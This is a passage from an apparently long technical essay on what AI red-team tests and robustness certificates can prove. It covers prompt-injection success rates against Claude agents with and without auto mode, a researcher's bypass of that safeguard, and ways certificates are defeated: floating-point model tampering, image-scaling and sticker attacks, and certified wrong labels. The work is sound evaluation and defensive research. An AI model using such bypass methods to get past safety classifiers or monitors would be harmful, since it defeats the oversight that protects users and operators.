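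When a test has a few failures, the limit is the failure rate at which there is a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. For small rates, it is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. With auto mode on, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios, which gives a limit of 3.6%. Opus 5 failed in none, but a difference of one failure is far too small to show that it is safer than Opus 4.8 when both have auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8, which is a clear difference.

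### Ten runs of the same scenario

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of the same safeguards in Claude Code, its coding agent. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 runs against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and the same was true of two other Claude models.

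If all 720 runs are independent, the upper limit is 0.4%. But an agent that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again, so ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of ten scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario have the same outcome, the test has only 72 independent trials and the limit is 4.1%.

The truth is usually somewhere in between. Let $m$ be the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always agree. A common correction divides the total number of runs by the design effect:

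$$\text{effective number of runs} = \frac{\text{runs}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own success rate. The table shows both methods applied to the Claude Code test.

| Correlation between runs | Effective number of runs | Limit from the design effect | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
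|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The correlation can't be estimated from a test without any successes, but the browser test allows a rough estimate. It also had ten attempts per scenario, and without safeguards 3.7% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. Depending on how the successes were distributed across those 11 scenarios, the correlation was between roughly 0.35 and 0.85. Under the beta-binomial model, a correlation in that range would put the limit for the Claude Code test between about 1% and 3%, though the correlation may be different with auto mode on.

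A tester who doesn't know the correlation can use the 4.1% limit. The share of runs that succeed can't exceed the share of scenarios with at least one success, so an upper limit on the share of scenarios also applies to the share of runs. This limit still assumes that the scenarios are independent. If many of them use variants of the same trick, the limit should be higher than 4.1%.

Testers who want a tighter limit should add scenarios instead of runs. With a correlation of 0.5, doubling the runs per scenario from ten to twenty raises the effective number only from 131 to 137, while doubling the scenarios raises it to 262.

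More runs do help show what a persistent attacker can achieve. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 without safeguards, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke 13 of the scenarios. With ten attempts per scenario, the attacker would have had about two successes on average, so most of the 13 would have looked safe. The 4.1% limit from the Claude Code test therefore applies to the share of scenarios an attacker can break within ten runs, not within 200.

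### Attacks that the test did not contain

Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a new attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) puts the attack's success rate at roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) cites Rehberger's own claim of 80%.

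The small sample doesn't explain the gap. Even if Rehberger had made only five attempts and succeeded in three, the 95% interval for his attack would run from 15% to 95%, far above the 4.1% limit. Both results can be correct because they concern different attacks. The limit accounts for chance in drawing 72 scenarios from a larger pool of similar ones, but not for attacks outside that pool.

Kaur shows formally that a clean result limits the average failure rate over the mix of inputs in the test. It doesn't limit the failure rate in deployment without some assumption that links the two mixes. Suppose that one attack in ten on a deployed agent uses a new method that works 60% of the time. The overall success rate is then at least 6%, even if every attack of the kinds tested fails. Once the method is public, attackers can use it every time, which could raise the rate to 60%.

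The commissioned test was also easier than an attack by someone who studies the target. Anthropic explains that the attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the systems in the test faced a fixed set of attacks designed for a different target. The same article reports worse results for auto mode in two other tests. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, missing 11%. Even after Anthropic had strengthened it, auto mode also missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into coding sessions. These tests measured different things from the one with 720 runs, but a reader who saw only the 0% would underestimate how often the safeguard lets something through.

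Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied to Rehberger that auto mode is a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. That seems right, and it means nobody should treat the 0% as a guarantee.

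### How much evidence a clean result provides

An upper limit shows which failure rates a clean test rules out. It doesn't show how far the test should move someone who is unsure whether a system is safe. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its chance if the system is safe. Suppose an unsafe system gives harmful answers to a share $p_u$ of prompts and a safe one to a smaller share $p_s$. For a clean result on $n$ independent prompts, the ratio is

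$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, with harm rates of 0.1% for the unsafe system and 0.05% for the safe one. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is 59.4% with the unsafe system and 77.1% with the safe one, so $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. For someone who thought the two equally likely before the test, this result lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

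To find the sample size that brings the ratio down to a chosen value $\tau$, one solves for $n$:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u - p_s}$$

The table gives the number of prompts for several harm rates. The last two columns assume, as Kaur does, that the safe system has half the harm rate of the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Rule the rate out with 95% confidence | Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | Cut the odds to a tenth |
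|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but not about rare ones. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 0.0014%, so developers need another kind of evidence for such harms.

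The threshold $\tau$ should depend on the stakes. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should require a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The algebra is correct, but one of the conclusions is easy to misread. Kaur writes that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the safe system, because the unsafe system would give about five harmful answers on average and the safe one between two and three. As Kaur acknowledges, a single harmful answer counts against the system only if the harm rate in question is below about 0.27%. The formulas also require independent prompts. Benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, which make clean results more likely at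 any given harm rate, so the sample sizes needed are larger than those in the table.

The same calculation applies to any kind of attack, with the attack's success rates in place of the harm rates. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. After one failed campaign, the ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. The rates below are illustrative examples from Kaur.

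| | Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Ratio after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign A | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| Campaign B | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Both campaigns break unsafe systems 90% of the time, yet one failure of campaign A is better evidence of safety than five failures of campaign B. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often an attack succeeds against unsafe systems than against safe ones, which an attack success rate doesn't show. A campaign counts as one trial here, however many messages it contains, because messages that each build on the reply to the last aren't independent tests.

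To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, which is a system they already know to be vulnerable. The natural control for measuring what auto mode adds is the same model without it. In the commissioned test of Claude Code, attacks on Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards had an average success rate of only 0.09%. At that rate, 720 independent runs produce 0.65 successes on average, so there was about a 52% chance of seeing no successes even if auto mode did nothing. The attacks did work on other systems, with a success rate of 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. The test is therefore decent evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks, but it shows almost nothing about whether auto mode adds protection.

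The browser test is much better in this respect. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. If auto mode made no difference, the chance of no attack succeeding in any of the 129 scenarios would be about one in 100,000.

### Forecasting rare failures in a large deployment

Developers test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. Testing a million queries before release is usually too expensive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict rare failures from a small test.

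For each query, they estimate the chance of a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability, by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. The test then provides a number for each query instead of a pass or a fail, and the highest numbers show how close the model came to failing. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
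2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, which gives the score to expect from the riskiest of $n$ queries, $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from their previous line.)

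The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test and the rest are extrapolated from the line.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
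|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Written as powers of ten, the first two probabilities are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter when the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, to −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and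 models, 72% of forecasts were that close.

Some forecasts miss by a lot. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, which is a factor of about 3,000. The errors are this large partly because most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and this happened 34% of the time. It happened 72% of the time with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

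All of this assumes that the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. This may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose future queries resemble their past ones. It fails for an attacker who adapts, using each refusal to write a better query, because his thousandth query comes from a different distribution than his first. The forecast estimates what happens when people keep trying the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to attackers who don't adapt, and even there the results depended on which model wrote the queries. In one example, queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher elicitation probabilities than those written by the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their probabilities rose faster with the number of queries.

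In most experiments, the largest deployment was less than a thousand times the size of the smallest test, so there is little direct evidence about forecasts for billions of queries. Developers could use the method to monitor a deployed model, updating the forecast as real queries come in. For attacks, it is better to treat the forecast as a minimum estimate of the risk, since anyone who searches cleverly should find riskier queries than the riskiest one in a random sample.

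### Reporting the size of a test

A report should give counts rather than only percentages: the number of scenarios, runs per scenario, successful runs, and scenarios with at least one success. Developers often leave some of these out. Kaur reviewed nine documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous if the report doesn't make clear what was counted. The 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers in total, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. So a reader can't work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

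The interval should treat the scenario as the unit, unless the testers have estimated the correlation between runs and used a model that accounts for it. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, supports this approach. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate each item's difficulty. Applied to attack tests, such a model can show how much results vary between scenarios and between runs of the same scenario. The guidance is about benchmarks in general, so it doesn't solve the problem of attacks missing from the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes voluntary practices that NIST has drafted for automated benchmarks, including a stage for analysis and reporting.

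Testers should choose the number of scenarios before running the test, based on the failure rate they need to rule out. To support a claim that attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios, they need 299 independent scenarios with no successful attack, about four times as many as in the Claude Code test. If they repair the system after a failure and test it again, they should use new scenarios and report both rounds.

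The report should also include the result of a positive control and the source of the attacks. A fair summary of the Claude Code test would be: "No attack succeeded in any of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. With 95% confidence, attacks of this kind succeed within ten runs in fewer than 4.1% of similar scenarios. The attackers optimized their attacks against an older model, and the same attacks rarely succeeded even without auto mode."

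## Proving a bound on accuracy under attack

A certificate covers every change within the budget, including those never tried in an attack, but only for one input and one model. There are two main ways to certify a classifier's predictions. A verifier analyses the network's arithmetic and tries to prove that no allowed change alters the label. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and a theorem bounds how far a small change to the input can shift the vote.

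### Interval bounds

Verifiers mostly work on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This invented network has one input $x$ and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.2$$

The output $m$ is the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label, so the network is right when $m$ is positive. The original input is $x = 0$, with a margin of 1.2, and the attacker may move $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1.

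Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −1 | 1 |
| $2x+1$ | −1 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $m$ | 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 3 − 0 + 0.2 = 3.2 |

The lower bound on the margin is negative, so it doesn't prove that the network is safe, even though the true margin never falls below 0.2. The bound is loose because it combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires $x$ to be at most −0.5, with $h_2 = 1$, which requires $x$ to be 1. The interval calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same input. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and the final ones are usually useless unless the developers trained the network to keep them tight.

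### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Better verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines that still contain $x$. Over this range $h_2$ is never above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $h_1$ is never below $a(2x+1)$ for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$m \;\geq\; a(2x+1) - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.2$$

With $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, the right side can still fall to −0.8. With $a = 1/4$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is −0.05 everywhere. The verifier α-CROWN uses gradients to search for good slopes, much as an attacker uses them to search for a good perturbation.

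The bound of −0.05 still isn't a proof, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Here it is enough to split on whether $h_2$ is active:

- If $x \leq 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $m = h_1 + 0.2$, which is at least 0.2.
- If $x \geq 0$, then $h_2 = x$ and $h_1 = 2x+1$, so $m = x + 1.2$, which is at least 1.2.

The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the prediction safe. If one case had failed, the verifier would have split it again on another neuron. Once it has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is linear and the verifier can solve the case exactly. Verifiers that always reach an answer, given enough time, are called complete. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique that builds each case's condition, such as $x \leq 0$, into the linear bounds, which lets a graphics processor work on many cases at once.

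The number of cases can double with every neuron whose state is uncertain, so fifty such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, explains that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest problems. A set of test networks that Edoardo Manino built for verifiers shows why. He encoded logic puzzles as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

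### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year. In each case, a tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must either report that the property holds or produce a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (93.8%); it reported proofs for 1,982 and found counterexamples for 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without branching solved 46%.

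| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

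A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest in the table, but in some of its cases the attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, and the attacker can change each colour value by at most 1/255, but their attention layers are much harder to bound than ReLU neurons. The shares in the last column aren't certified accuracies, because the organizers of several benchmarks left out images that a simple method could certify.

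Even VGG-16 is much smaller than a language model such as Llama-3-8B, which has 58 times as many parameters. These results therefore give no reason to doubt the National Academies committee's judgement that verification can't yet provide meaningful guarantees for foundation models.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing needs no access to the network's internals. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary "base" classifier, and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the image, and $p$ the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the vote can't change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

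$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The distance is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of votes can't change much. For the worst base classifier, the share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$.

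| Distance moved | Lowest possible share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, say 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Classify a large number of new copies, say 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the true share, say at 99.9%, and use it as $p$.
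4. If the limit is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise, report the label and its radius.

The second sample has to be new because a label that won the first vote by luck would have an inflated count in the first sample. With a 99.9% confidence limit, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image, or an average of at most one per 1,000 test images. An attacker who can resubmit a borderline image gets another chance at such an error each time.

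Sampling is slow. On hardware that classifies 1,000 images per second, certifying one image takes 100 seconds, and certifying a test set of 1,000 takes 28 hours. Fewer copies give a weaker limit and so a smaller radius, as the table shows for $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99.1% of them agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.16 | 1.91 |

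The last column gives the largest radius that can be certified for any image. This limit is proportional to $\sigma$, and it is 0.95 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results on handwritten digits that are consistent with this limit. Standard smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a certified accuracy of 69.0% at radius 0.75 and 0% at radius 1. The accuracy drops to zero because the noise level and the number of copies cap the certified radius below 1, and an attack at radius 1 might well fail on most of the images.

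The certificate applies to the vote, not to the base classifier, so the deployed system also has to vote on every input. Developers will be tempted to use fewer copies in deployment than in the test. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which presents a method meant to reduce the computation smoothing needs, used up to 100,000 copies on a small graphics computer but only 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi. If the deployed system uses too few copies, it may abstain more often or return a different label from the one the tester certified.

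### Training networks to be certifiable

Adversarial training can make a network robust and still leave it hard to certify, since it does nothing to tighten a verifier's bounds. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. For each training image, the developer carries the interval through the network and computes the highest loss that the final bounds allow. This overestimates the worst-case loss, while an attack underestimates it. The method MTL-IBP mixes the two:

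$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{bound}}$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the network easier to verify, but usually less accurate on clean images.

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark with cases from six networks trained in this way. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, describes the networks as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The table shows four of the six networks.

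| Test set and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

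At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but it isn't necessarily less robust. Its true robust accuracy on these images lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the narrow network's lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. Reporting only the certified figures would hide this overlap.

At 8/255, the network classifies only 57.19% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary models exceed 99%, although part of that gap comes from the network's small size. Some researchers try to recover clean accuracy by training the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) claims a new state of the art for ReLU networks with this approach, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea at the same three budgets.

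Developers can also build the guarantee into the network's design. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the scores by more than $Ld$. If the winning label's score exceeds the runner-up's by $M$, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below $M/(L\sqrt{2})$ can alter the label. For $L = 1$ and scores of 2.1 and 1.4, this radius is 0.49. Computing it takes one run of the network, with no solver or sampling. But multiplying the layers' constants badly overestimates $L$ for ordinary networks. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give a bound of 1,024. Developers therefore constrain every layer to a constant of 1 and train for large margins. Standard attention layers have no finite constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

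For smoothing, the base classifier has to recognize noisy images. Developers either train it on noisy images or first clean each noisy image with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines such a denoiser with a large classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. With this kind of system, Carlini and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 in 2023. Diffusion-based methods still had the best ImageNet results in the comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The method presented in that paper is less accurate on ImageNet but 9 to 12 times faster.

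At larger radii, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, with clean accuracies of 85.4% and 72.3%. These results beat every other method in the paper's comparison. However, the paper also reports a certified accuracy of 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with $\sigma = 0.25$, which is puzzling because the smoothing formula would require about 10¹⁶ noisy copies per image, all with the same label. Either the certificate relies on something besides the vote or the figure is wrong, and the headline scores are hard to rely on until it is clear which.

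These radii are also smaller than they sound. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can shift every colour value by only 0.33/255, and a budget of 1.5 allows just under 1/255. A certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5 is therefore no evidence about robustness to the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

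Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, whose limited precision makes results depend on the order of additions. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about the exact network therefore does not apply to the deployed one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already used this difference to find inputs that refuted the robustness claims of a complete verifier.

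A cautious method may leave enough slack to absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a Lipschitz-based certifier whose developers had formally proved it correct for exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image models, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the models' usual budgets, his search found none among the test images.

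He then assumed an attacker who supplies the model. The attacker adds a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel and don't affect the Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's results stay the same. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding wipes out small differences between images.

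The altered model for handwritten digits still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual budget. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. With similar changes to two other models, he refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. Since his search could have missed some counterexamples, the true shares may be higher. A buyer who certifies a model from an untrusted supplier should use a method that also bounds rounding error. Murray's certifier does this, and it rejected every certificate he had refuted.

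Verifiers are also programs with bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. (The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't show how often a tool certified something unsafe.)

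The organizers can't catch every false proof, because they accept a tool's report that a property holds unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, one of the entrants, only searches for counterexamples and in most cases reports a property as proved if the outputs it found exclude a violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound, but the organizers counted 204 of them as correct.

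ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, even though it had solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 cases and given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its transformer results may be correct, but the designers of the transformer benchmark warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

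### Attacks outside the proof

A proof about a network covers changes to the network's input, but an attacker may alter the data before it is preprocessed. If a system shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels by keeping one pixel in about 240, an attacker who changes only those pixels, 0.4% of the photograph, controls the whole image that the model receives. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated attacks on image scaling in 2019. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 at the model's input remains true, but it doesn't cover this attacker, whose changes to that input are much larger.

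Researchers can include camera movement in the proof. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP contains images from a simulated camera that moves slightly, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 cases, six of them by finding counterexamples. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and the rotations 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera shakes on a moving robot.

The safeNLP benchmark has a similar gap for text. It tests small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognize when a user asks whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Each box in the benchmark is the smallest one that contains the points for a set of generated rewordings of one sentence. The winning verifier proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither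 result settles whether a person can fool the classifier. A proof covers only the points in its box, and a user's own rewording may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces.

Most proofs don't cover stickers either. A patch covering 1% of a 224 by 224 image contains about 1,500 pixel values. If each of them changes by half its range, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is 19, but the worked example above only certifies changes up to 1.16. A certificate against stickers has to cover patches of a stated size.

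A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Testers know the right labels, so they can count only correct predictions towards certified accuracy. In deployment the right labels are unknown, and the system will certify some of its mistakes. An attacker can exploit this with a change that exceeds the budget but still looks natural, moving the image so far into the region the classifier assigns to a wrong label that the system certifies it. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein used subtle shifts of colour and shading to make certified classifiers issue strong certificates for wrong labels. An operator therefore can't use certificates to detect attacks. A certificate for the label also doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the confidence score, which needs its own bound.

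### What a certified figure has to state

The table gives invented entries for two systems. The verified network is the one from the earlier example with 1,000 test images.

| Item | Verified network | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 per colour value | $\ell_2$, radius 0.5, colours scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Where the attacker acts | On the image after resizing | On the image after resizing |
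| Right when clean | 950 | 810 |
| Right and certified | 600 | 620 |
| The remaining images | 240 with a counterexample, 110 undecided, 50 wrong when clean | 190 right but with a smaller radius, 150 wrong, 40 abstentions |
| Method | Name and version of the verifier; 1,000 seconds per image | $\sigma = 0.25$; 100 copies to pick the label and 100,000 to certify it |
| Chance of a false certificate | None in exact arithmetic; rounding not covered | At most 0.1% per image; rounding not covered |
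| Deployed system | Same parameters and number format | Same base classifier, noise and number of copies |

The 620 doesn't make the smoothed classifier the safer of the two, since its certificates allow a far smaller shift of every colour value.

Testers should list undecided images separately from those with a counterexample. They should also attack the certified images, using the deployed code on the deployed hardware. If a change within the budget alters the label of a verified image, there is a fault in the verifier, the code or the arithmetic. For a smoothed classifier, a changed label does not necessarily mean there is a fault, because a few false certificates are possible even when everything works as intended.

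## Proving bounds on confidence and on prediction sets

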